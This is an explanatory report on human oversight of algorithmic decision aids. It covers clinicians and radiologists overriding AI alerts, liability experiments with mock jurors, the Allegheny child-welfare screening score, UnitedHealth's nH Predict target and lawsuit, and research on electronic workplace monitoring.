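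Reviewers can learn more about a decision by looking at the patient's circumstances. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode about half of medication alerts. Override rates elsewhere range from 49% to 96%, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. In the 2014 study, 53% of overrides were appropriate on average, ranging from 12% for warnings about kidney function to 92% for allergy warnings. A hospital that treated every override as suspect would waste time on the allergy warnings, where the problem is usually the alert, and might miss the danger in overrides of kidney warnings.

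Optional comments are rarer but can be more useful. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, studied alerts that encouraged doctors to reduce diabetes medicines in older patients. The alerts had not significantly changed treatment in a randomised trial. Clinicians commented on 764 of 66,634 alerts (about 1%). In 308 comments they disagreed with the guideline, and in 203 they said the alert fitted poorly with their work, for example because it reached a clinician who was not responsible for the medicine. These comments identify problems that designers could fix, but they come from the few clinicians who chose to comment, so they are a poor guide to what the others thought.

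### Telling thought from compliance

A written reason is better evidence that the doctor thought about the decision when it includes a fact about the patient that others can check and the rule did not take into account. One doctor justified a PSA test by noting bone pain and an earlier high result that the patient had refused to have investigated. The doctor wanted to rule out cancer that had spread, so the usual argument against screening did not apply. A reason such as "Benefits outweigh risk" meets the requirement but doesn't explain the decision, because it would fit any patient and any drug.

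The length of a justification is a poor guide to how useful it is. Another clinician wrote only that they were "covering for" a colleague, which doesn't defend the prescription but does explain that they may have been continuing someone else's treatment. A long, polished reason can be one the clinician came up with after deciding.

The timing of the prompts encourages such defences, because clinicians saw them only after they had chosen a drug or test. In the opioid trial, clinicians went ahead with 394 of the 447 prescriptions that triggered the guideline. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that most had already considered the alternatives and made up their minds. Asking clinicians for the relevant facts before they place an order might capture more of their thinking, but no trial here compared the two approaches.

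Doctors who expect to be asked for a justification may also reconsider before they order a drug. If they decide against it, they write nothing, so the record contains justifications only from cases where the requirement did not change the decision. A hospital cannot tell from the justifications alone whether the requirement made its doctors think. It would need to compare their prescribing with that of doctors who did not face the requirement, and count both the prescriptions that patients needed and those they didn't. If the requirement reduced both equally, doctors were probably avoiding having to write a justification.

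## Radiologists who expect blame for overruling AI

A radiologist who overrules an AI system may have to defend the decision years later, even though she may not have to write a justification at the time. Many radiologists now use software that flags possible abnormalities in scans and X-rays. Some hospitals keep the software's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If the software flagged a cancer that the radiologist dismissed, anyone who reviews the case can compare its finding with hers.

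### One missed shadow, reviewed twice

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on a chest X-ray, takes it for a blood vessel and reports the image as normal. Eighteen months later, the patient has lung cancer in the same spot. A colleague who reviews the old X-ray knows where the tumour grew, so the shadow looks more obvious to him than it did to her. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning that an event happened, that it was more predictable than it was. He may also call her reading careless because the patient came to harm, although he would have accepted the same reading if the shadow had been a blood vessel. This is outcome bias, judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person could have known.

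Now suppose the file also shows that AI software drew a box around the shadow before she signed her report. The colleague no longer has to imagine that someone could have spotted the tumour, because the software did. He can fairly expect more of a radiologist who had a warning, but he can't tell from the file how often such warnings are wrong.

In a hypothetical hospital, 12 of 1,000 patients have cancer. The AI flags 100 patients' X-rays, and 10 of those patients have cancer. A flagged patient therefore has a 10% chance of cancer, compared with 1.2% for all patients, which justifies a careful second look. But a radiologist who agreed with every flag would send 90 people without cancer for more tests. A reviewer who sees only one case, in which the flag was correct, could easily mistake a 10% warning for a near-certain one.

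### How mock jurors judged a missed finding

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

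| What participants learned | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing, plus how often its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality, plus how often its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

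When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, the share siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when there was no AI. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was not significantly lower than when there was no AI.

Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggested to AJMC (2026), a healthcare journal, that people judge radiologists harshly because they think AI is more accurate than it is. The brain-bleed results support this, since telling participants how often the flags were wrong removed the whole penalty. In the cancer case, the same information made only a small and statistically insignificant difference, so a hospital can't rely on disclosing error rates to protect its radiologists in every kind of case.

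*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) offers another possible explanation. In three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether human or machine, and in one study those who blamed one agent more tended to blame the other less. When the AI finds a bleed that the radiologist misses, only the radiologist has failed. But by the same logic, a radiologist should share the blame when the AI also misses the bleed, yet the AI's failure did little to reduce how much mock jurors blamed her.

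The patient came to harm in every version of the experiment, so it isolates the effect of the AI's finding but does not measure outcome bias. Measuring outcome bias would require a version in which the radiologist made the same decision and the patient stayed well. Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, also point out that participants had fewer details than real jurors would. The penalty for overruling AI may not apply to every profession, since the public did not blame bail judges significantly more for rejecting an algorithm than for following it.

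### Advice about treatment

An earlier paper, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), reported an experiment on whether doctors are safer from liability when they follow AI advice that departs from normal practice. American adults judged a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

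In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The table groups the results by the treatment the patient received.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI recommended it | Standard dose, AI advised against it | Large dose, AI recommended it | Large dose, AI advised against it |
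|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the first experiment, doctors were rated 1.22 points more reasonable when they gave the dose the AI recommended, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by another 0.68 points. Ratings were therefore highest for doctors who followed both the AI and normal practice, and lowest for those who followed neither.

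When the AI recommended the large dose, Americans in 2020 rated a doctor who rejected the advice and followed normal practice slightly lower than one who accepted it. In the later samples, the two ratings were statistically equivalent. Doctors who fear that courts will punish them for following unusual AI advice may therefore have at least as much reason to worry about rejecting it.

Tacconelli and colleagues call the American results a successful replication, and the pattern was the same. But the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of the difference it made in 2020. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

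These ratings also don't separate disobeying the AI from making an error. As Tobia and colleagues note, the AI was wrong when the doctor accepted its advice and right when the doctor rejected it. The experiments therefore don't show how people would judge a doctor who rejected bad advice and then made a different mistake.

### Patients who have not been harmed

People can think less of a radiologist for disagreeing with AI even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine being screened for lung cancer. The radiologist found a low risk and recommended another scan in six months. When participants heard only from the radiologist, 63% chose to wait, compared with 48% when they also read that an AI had found a medium risk and recommended immediate tests.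 Participants also rated the radiologist lower when the AI disagreed, at 6.8 out of 10 compared with 7.5.

Nobody had yet learned whether the patient had cancer, so neither hindsight nor outcome bias can explain the lower rating. Some participants may have believed the AI, which would be a sensible reason to want the test.

Radiologists who recommended more testing than the AI were rated as highly as those who agreed with it. Madanay and colleagues conclude that radiologists may be penalized only for recommending less testing than the AI. However, no group read about a radiologist who recommended immediate tests without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the AI's lower estimate lowered the more cautious radiologist's ratings.

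### How much the person could contribute

Observers can also expect too much of someone who works with a good machine. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, measure a person's responsibility by how much of their behaviour the machine's output leaves unexplained:

Responsibility = H(action, given the machine's output) / H(action)

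H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a person always does what the machine indicates, an observer can predict exactly what the person will do from the machine's output, and responsibility is 0. If the person ignores the machine, responsibility is 1. When two answers are equally common, responsibility is 0.47 for a person who agrees with the machine 90% of the time and 0.08 for one who agrees 99% of the time.

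Douer and Meyer tested 30 pairs of engineering students. One student sorted factory items into intact and defective with the help of an alert system, while the other watched from behind. Each pair used an accurate system and a weaker one that was only as good as the student. Both students then rated the user's responsibility from 1 to 7.

| | Accurate system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility if the user had relied on the system optimally | 12% | 69% |
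| Responsibility measured from the user's choices | 49% | 81% |
| User's own rating | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Observer's rating | 3.1 | 4.2 |

With the accurate system, observers rated users as more responsible than the users rated themselves, and users who relied on it optimally would have contributed very little. Observers' ratings were slightly lower than the users' own for the weaker system, so observers did not always overstate responsibility. Their main error was adjusting too little for the difference between the systems. Users also trusted the accurate system less than they should have, so the observers' ratings partly reflected the behavior they saw.

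Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found a larger gap between calculated and assigned responsibility in a dairy factory. They calculated that the best possible operator would always follow the automation during a common fault, which made the operator's responsibility zero. Managers still assigned the operator much more.

If hospital managers think the same way, a radiologist could be blamed for following an AI that is usually better than she is. But the formula measures only what a person adds, not what the job requires. A hospital that pays a radiologist to check the AI can reasonably expect her to do so, even if she rarely finds a mistake.

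### Why expected blame could lead to extra tests

A defensive decision is one that a person makes because it is easier to defend, though they think another is better. The mock jurors' answers suggest how an AI flag could produce one. Suppose a radiologist counts a verdict against her as a cost of 100 and an unnecessary follow-up scan as a cost of 2. If every missed bleed went before a jury, missing one would cost her 56.3 on average without AI and 72.9 after an AI flag. She avoids the most blame by ordering a scan whenever the chance of a bleed exceeds:

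- without AI: 2 / 56.3 = 3.6%
- after an AI flag: 2 / 72.9 = 2.7%

Suppose the radiologist has taken the AI's flag into account and puts the chance of a bleed at 3%. She would then order the scan only because she expects more blame for missing a bleed that the AI had flagged. Most missed bleeds would never reach a jury, which raises both thresholds but leaves their ratio unchanged.

Grayson Baird, a researcher on the mock-juror studies, makes a similar argument in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He says that radiologists are under pressure to agree with AI because wrongly disagreeing can be held against them, and that patients then bear the cost of follow-up tests. The studies support the first claim, but they did not observe radiologists at work, so they cannot show that anyone orders more tests as a result.

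### Readings when the AI's result is kept

A small pilot study tested this more directly. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide for each image whether the patient needed a CT scan. The first session had no AI. In later sessions, the researchers supplied invented AI results, 12 of them wrong, and told the radiologists either that the results would be kept or that they would be deleted.

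| | Unneeded scans recommended (8 patients wrongly flagged) | Cancers missed (4 patients wrongly called normal) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |

Radiologists recommended more unneeded scans when they believed the AI's result would be kept on record (p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with the AI seemed safer in that condition, but they did not measure what the radiologists feared.

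The analysis covered only five radiologists, who made 40 readings of the wrongly flagged X-rays in each condition, so the difference of 5.5 percentage points amounts to about two readings. The wrong advice had a far larger effect than keeping it on record. All six radiologists who took part, including one whose results the researchers excluded, are among the paper's authors, although they did not know the study's real purpose at the time.

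None of the pilot's participants faced a real patient or a possible lawsuit. The researchers argue that this probably made the effect smaller than it would be in practice. That is plausible, but a radiologist who could be sued might also examine the image more carefully. The pilot can't show how much this would offset the pull towards agreeing with the AI.

Other experiments show that wrong AI advice can easily change readings even when no stored record is mentioned. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays). Very experienced readers rated 82% of them correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. So if a hospital found its radiologists agreeing with false alarms, it couldn't conclude that they were protecting themselves from blame, because they might have believed the AI.

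A breast-imaging simulation comes closer to separating what doctors believed from what they did. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified images and chose how to manage each patient. When the AI's estimate was wrong, they changed the patient's management to follow it in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. These changes look defensive because the trainees acted against their own reading, but the researchers did not vary blame, and the trainees may have seen the AI's estimate as a good reason to reconsider the plan.

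### What doctors say they fear

Surveys can show whether doctors expect blame, but not whether that expectation changes their decisions. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and had an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds. Twenty-one said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

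Some radiologists may therefore be tempted to follow advice they don't believe. Twenty said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and a few wrote that they consulted colleagues more often because of the alarms. But the survey had no question about whether anyone had changed a report or recommended a test to protect themselves.

Doctors in other specialties have similar worries. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, doctors were wary of the legal risk of acting against an AI recommendation. One gave the example of a tool that flags a suicide risk when the conversation with the patient suggests otherwise.

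The fear may fade with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports interviews at a British hospital service that introduced AI to prioritise chest X-rays. Some radiologists were slightly wary of disagreeing with it at first but soon became comfortable overriding it, because they also knew the patient's history and had earlier images. The interviews recorded only how confident the radiologists felt, so they don't establish whether the risk of blame had fallen.

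### Reading before or after the AI

Radiologists may be able to reduce the blame they face for disagreeing with AI by reading the image before they see the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* tested this with 282 mock jurors. They read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while in the other she read it first without AI and then again with the result.

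| Radiologist's procedure | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| One reading, with the AI's result | 74.7% |
| One reading without it, then another with it | 52.9% |

The mistake and the harm were identical, so participants evidently gave the radiologist credit for her procedure. The experiment does not show whether they valued her independent first opinion or just that she had looked twice. A version in which she did both readings after seeing the AI's result would separate these explanations.

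AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. This explanation is odd, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. A more plausible explanation is that a single reading looked hasty. According to AJMC, it is also unknown whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

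A procedure that looks better to jurors may not make readings more accurate. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays and then saw the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, so giving their own answer first did not stop participants from abandoning correct ones. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so these figures don't show whether answering first helped.

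Saving a radiologist's first reading would let a hospital count how often she changes it after seeing the AI's answer, but it would also make those changes visible to others. The freelancers on Upwork rejected good advice when an evaluator could see how often they switched to the AI's answer, and Tetlock's participants defended opinions they had already committed to. A radiologist who has recorded "no bleed" might be slower to accept a correct flag from the AI. That could harm patients, even if her procedure looked more careful to a jury.

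In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's output. Some changed their classification because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, greater trust in the AI was the main reason. A log of first and final readings would show the changes in classification, but not whether the radiologist had looked at the image again or just deferred to the AI, unless the radiologist also recorded the reason.

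Some services wait even longer to show the AI's result. AuntMinnie describes a company that runs its AI after the radiologist has signed the report and has a second radiologist settle any disagreement. This keeps the AI from influencing the first report. But without prompt review, a late flag could stay on file with no one acting on it until the patient came to harm. Some of the radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues worried about results arriving after they had signed off, and one commented that the AI could "frame" them.

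## Caseworkers and care managers whose agreement with a score is tracked

Some employers count how often their staff depart from a computer's score. This gives staff a more regular reason to agree with the computer than the risk of a jury trial does, because few missed findings reach a jury and those that do take years. The count could cause reactivity, a change in behaviour that comes from being observed or measured. Staff can improve their figure by agreeing more often, without examining any case more carefully.

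Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania have described this pressure to researchers. Managers at a large American health insurer went further, according to press reports, and told staff how closely to match an algorithm's predictions.

### The Allegheny score

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on hundreds of items in government records, such as criminal cases and earlier reports about a family. The tool scores each report from 1 to 20. The first version predicted both further reports and removal from home. Later versions predict only how likely a judge is to order a child's removal within two years.

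The law requires some allegations, such as sexual abuse, to go to an investigator. For the rest, the screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. The tool receives the caller's account only as a broad category, such as neglect or conflict between parent and child.

In the tool's first years, a score of 18 or more for removal made a report a "mandatory screen-in", but staff could still close the report without an investigation if a supervisor approved. The rules have since changed, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults. The investigators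 who visit families never see the score.

### Monthly figures on overrides

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes about 37.5 hours of observations and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. Workers had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the mandatory screen-ins. They did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but felt they had overridden too often in some months. One supervisor believed that "someone's watching to make sure that the majority" of the high-risk reports went to investigators.

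Some workers said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgment. This could happen when a caller described something minor but the family's records produced a high score. A supervisor recalled helping screeners decide whether they had to send such a report for investigation, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

The analytics team may have wanted the figures to find faults in the tool, but the workers had to guess at the purpose and assumed the team wanted fewer overrides. Amazon's employees did much the same when they inflated their AI use to climb a ranking that supposedly did not count.

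Overriding a high-risk report also took more work because staff had to write an explanation, a one-sided rule like those at the Home Office and in Poland's job centres. The tool's designers hoped that writing would make people reflect and reveal mistaken scores. Workers found the explanations tedious to write and were unsure whether anyone used them. When someone did reply, it was usually to explain why the score was right, and some workers stopped offering feedback.

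One supervisor also faced pressure in the other direction, from investigators who complained about cases she had sent them only because of the high-risk rule. She found it hard to explain her decisions to them because they could not see the score. Only the investigator and the family experienced an unnecessary investigation, whereas the analytics team could count unnecessary overrides.

Workers could also influence the score itself. When entering allegation types, one worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" if this seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. The county told staff little about how the tool worked, to discourage this kind of manipulation. Staff responded by betting on what the score would be and by rerunning the tool with a family member left out. If a worker adjusts the inputs until the score looks reasonable, the record will show agreement even though the worker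 disagreed with the first score.

These interviews are the most direct account of having one's agreement with a score counted. A worker who admits acting against her own judgment is describing something more serious than discomfort. But interviews with 13 people in one office can't show how often workers did this, and Kawakami and colleagues did not measure stress. The interviews also can't separate the effects of the monthly count, the default and the written explanation, because all three applied to the same high-risk reports.

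In its 2024 account, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services repeats the complaints about pressure without disputing them. It argues that the workers' limited knowledge of the tool also undermined their trust in it. Overall, it concludes that the county has used the tool prudently and without overriding human participation, and it bases this conclusion partly on research into what staff did when the score was wrong.

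### Decisions when the score was faulty

That research made use of a technical error. For part of the tool's first 17 months, some database queries returned zeros for information that existed, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

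| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Would have scored 18 or more, before the tool | 58% |
| Should have had the mandatory flag, after the tool | 71% |
| Displayed the flag, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Displayed the flag by mistake | 57% |

Staff closed about a third of the flagged reports, although each closure needed a supervisor's approval. The county cites an earlier study that put the rate of such overrides at about a quarter. Both rates are far above the one recorded in Poland, which was less than 1%.

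Staff also seem to have noticed many of the faulty scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and around 30% of the others. Screeners had heard the caller's account and could look up the correct records. The recalculated score is only another prediction, but investigators' later decisions support the screeners' judgment. Investigators opened a case in more than half of the investigated reports whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports in that band.

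The evidence on mistaken flags is weaker. Staff investigated 57% of mistakenly flagged reports, against 66% of all flagged reports. Some of the mistakenly flagged reports may have involved families with a true score of 17, whom staff would have investigated anyway. Nobody can tell how many investigations the mistaken flags caused without knowing how often staff would have investigated the same families without a flag.

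This record is compatible with what the workers told Kawakami and colleagues. A person can override a third of flagged reports and still defer to the score on borderline ones. The decisions also date from 2016 and 2017, while the interviews took place after the tool had been in use for about five years. Workers believed they had become less likely to disagree with it over that time. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience of screening without a score helped staff catch the errors. Newer staff would not have had that experience.

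Seniority also makes individuals harder to compare. Senior screeners in Allegheny persistently recommended investigation more often, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022). A screener who recommends investigating more reports of every kind will agree with more high scores and fewer low ones, whatever she thinks of the tool. If managers count only overrides of high scores, she will look more compliant than a colleague who trusts the tool just as much.

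### A trial without a required level of agreement

A similar score improved children's safety in Larimer County, Colorado, where staff could ignore it without professional repercussions. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could look up a score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen set of households, and the software showed no score for the rest.

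| What the researchers compared | Result with access to the score |
|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for injuries | 21% lower |
| Index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment | 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046) |
| Children in the worst 1% of that index | 60% fewer |
| Overall rate of investigation | No change |

The result for the index is barely statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned the comparison of the worst 1%. Still, hospital records are a much better measure of whether decisions improved than a count of how often workers followed the score.

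A count of agreement would probably have missed the improvement, because access to the score did not lead teams to investigate more high-scoring children. They investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm, and fewer of those in better health. Their notes suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, they had more time to discuss what had changed at home. The score took no account of the current allegation, so the workers had important information that the algorithm lacked. The loan officer in the invented example who checked more carefully improved in the same way.

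Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if high scores had made investigation compulsory. Workers who had the score but kept their discretion probably did better than that rule would have. Nobody tried the rule, so the estimate rests on assumptions about families the teams did not investigate. Still, it is a reason to doubt that Allegheny would gain from pushing its override rate towards zero.

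The Colorado teams kept something close to a decision log. They wrote down the family's details, their discussion and their decision, and they recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available. So people can judge independently even when the score and their decision are written down. But the trial varied only access to the score, and managers didn't track any group's agreement with it. Teams may also behave differently from a lone screener and her supervisor. The trial can't show that the lack of pressure to agree caused the benefits, but it does show that a risk score can help without that pressure.

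### The 1% target at naviHealth

UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, owns a company formerly called naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital. That company's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need. Many of the patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the public insurance for older Americans.

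A 2023 investigation of the algorithm by Casey Ross and Bob Herman in the health news outlet STAT found that the insurer had pressured medical staff to end payments "in lockstep with" the algorithm's calculations, as KFF Health News put it in its summary, *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege*. Internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, is summarising STAT's reporting.

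UnitedHealth has replied that the tool does not make coverage decisions. It describes the prediction as a guide for families and care providers, and says that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. This could be true even if STAT's account is accurate, because a person could make every decision and still expect to be disciplined for deciding differently from the algorithm.

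In one of STAT's cases, a 1% margin would be about four hours. According to the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, an algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day.

A target might instead apply to the average across a care manager's patients, so she could extend one patient's stay, but someone else would have to leave early. Suppose she has ten patients with predicted stays of 17 days each. The total is 170 days, and the margin is 1.7 days. If one patient develops an infection and needs five extra days, she has to cut 3.3 days from the other nine patients' stays or miss the target. Her decisions about patients who are recovering as expected then depend on another patient's infection.

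A target like this can also make an algorithm look more accurate than it is. If care managers end payment on the predicted day, most patients will leave at about that time, so predicted and actual stays will match closely whether or not the patients were well enough to go home.

Appeals could reveal some of the mistakes. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Critics often call the 90% the algorithm's error rate, which is wrong, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. No one would review the other 99,800 denials, so a company that relied on appeals to find mistakes would learn very little about them.

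### The lawsuit

The families filed their case in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. In February 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to continue, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* page.

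Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the dispute over evidence has centred on whether the insurer kept its contractual promises. Its plan documents said that clinicians would make coverage decisions. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge largely sided with the families on their request for internal documents, granting at least part of it in six of seven categories, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues).

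At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its formal answer and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts. The families want to represent other patients in a class action, but the court has not yet decided whether they can, or whether the algorithm, or any target based on it, led to wrongful denials.

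### What a target adds to a log

A log lets someone look at an override and ask whether it was justified. Under a target, a justified override counts against the person just as much as a careless one. In the earlier model of blame, this adds a penalty t to every override, whether right or wrong, so the threshold for overriding becomes:

(c_o + j + t)/(c_a + c_o)

With the same values as before (c_o = c_a = 1 and j = 0.2), the threshold without a target is 60%. A penalty of 0.5 raises it to 85%. A penalty of 1 raises it above 100%, so no evidence about the patient is strong enough to meet it.

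Most agreement targets allow some overrides, so the penalty for an override depends on when it happens. Suppose a screener may override five high scores a month and receives a warning for the sixth. Her first few overrides carry little risk, but after the fifth she needs far stronger evidence to make another. Two families in identical circumstances could then receive different decisions because one call came on the 3rd and the other on the 28th. A screener who plans ahead would save her overrides for the clearest cases, which is fairer but still means accepting some scores that she thinks are wrong.

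Researchers can look for an informal target by comparing similar cases across the month. If staff close to a suspected limit agree with the score more often at the end of the month, they are probably responding to the count of their disagreements. Allegheny's workers thought they had crossed an "unspoken line" in some months, so the county could check its records for this pattern.

Targets for agreement are not always harmful. In the mid-Atlantic city where 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm, a limit on overrides might well have improved decisions on average. A limit can also make treatment more consistent across staff. But managers can't know that a limit will help until they have found out how good the overrides are, and then they could instead restrict overrides only for the staff or kinds of case where they do badly.

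### Stress and satisfaction under electronic monitoring

The accounts from Allegheny and naviHealth are about the tracking of agreement, but they include no comparison group and no measurements of stress. Research on electronic monitoring at work has both, but it mostly covers the tracking of other things, such as phone calls, keystrokes and the pace of work. Applying its results to decision logs is therefore an extrapolation.

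*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of 70 independent samples.

| Outcome | Average correlation with being monitored |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 |

The effects on stress and satisfaction are small. If half of a workforce is monitored, a correlation of 0.11 means a randomly chosen monitored worker has about a 56% chance of being more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one, compared with 50% if there were no difference. On average, monitoring did not make people work better.

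Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, which covers 94 samples and 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and that it increases stress whatever form it takes. Workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was less invasive and when employers were open about it. The two analyses draw on much of the same research, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

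Allegheny's workers disliked not knowing what rate of overrides was acceptable. Telling them would have ended that uncertainty, but it would also have given them a target. The county could avoid setting a target by telling staff that no such rate exists and discussing individual overrides on their merits, provided that staff believed it.

An average effect of zero on performance may also hide opposite reactions. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reviews an older experiment in which monitoring beyond a certain level reduced effort, as if close supervision had weakened people's own motivation. It also reviews a field experiment at call centres, where workers took more advantage when they were less likely to be caught. A decision log could have both effects in one office. A careless clerk might become less inclined to approve everything, while a conscientious one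 might come to believe that her judgment no longer counts.

### When AI does the monitoring

Logs can contain more decisions than any manager has time to read, so employers may ask an AI system to review them. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with about 1,200 people in total. Participants recalled being monitored, came up with ideas while supposedly under surveillance, or imagined working in a call centre. Those monitored by an algorithm generally felt they had less autonomy than those monitored by a person, and they criticised the monitoring more. They also performed worse in the two experiments that involved coming up with ideas.

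In the call-centre experiment, participants reacted to an imagined job. Describing the algorithm as a way to help workers develop, rather than to evaluate them, reduced both their sense of lost autonomy and their wish to resist. In a real job, an employee who has seen a colleague disciplined over the same data may not believe that description.

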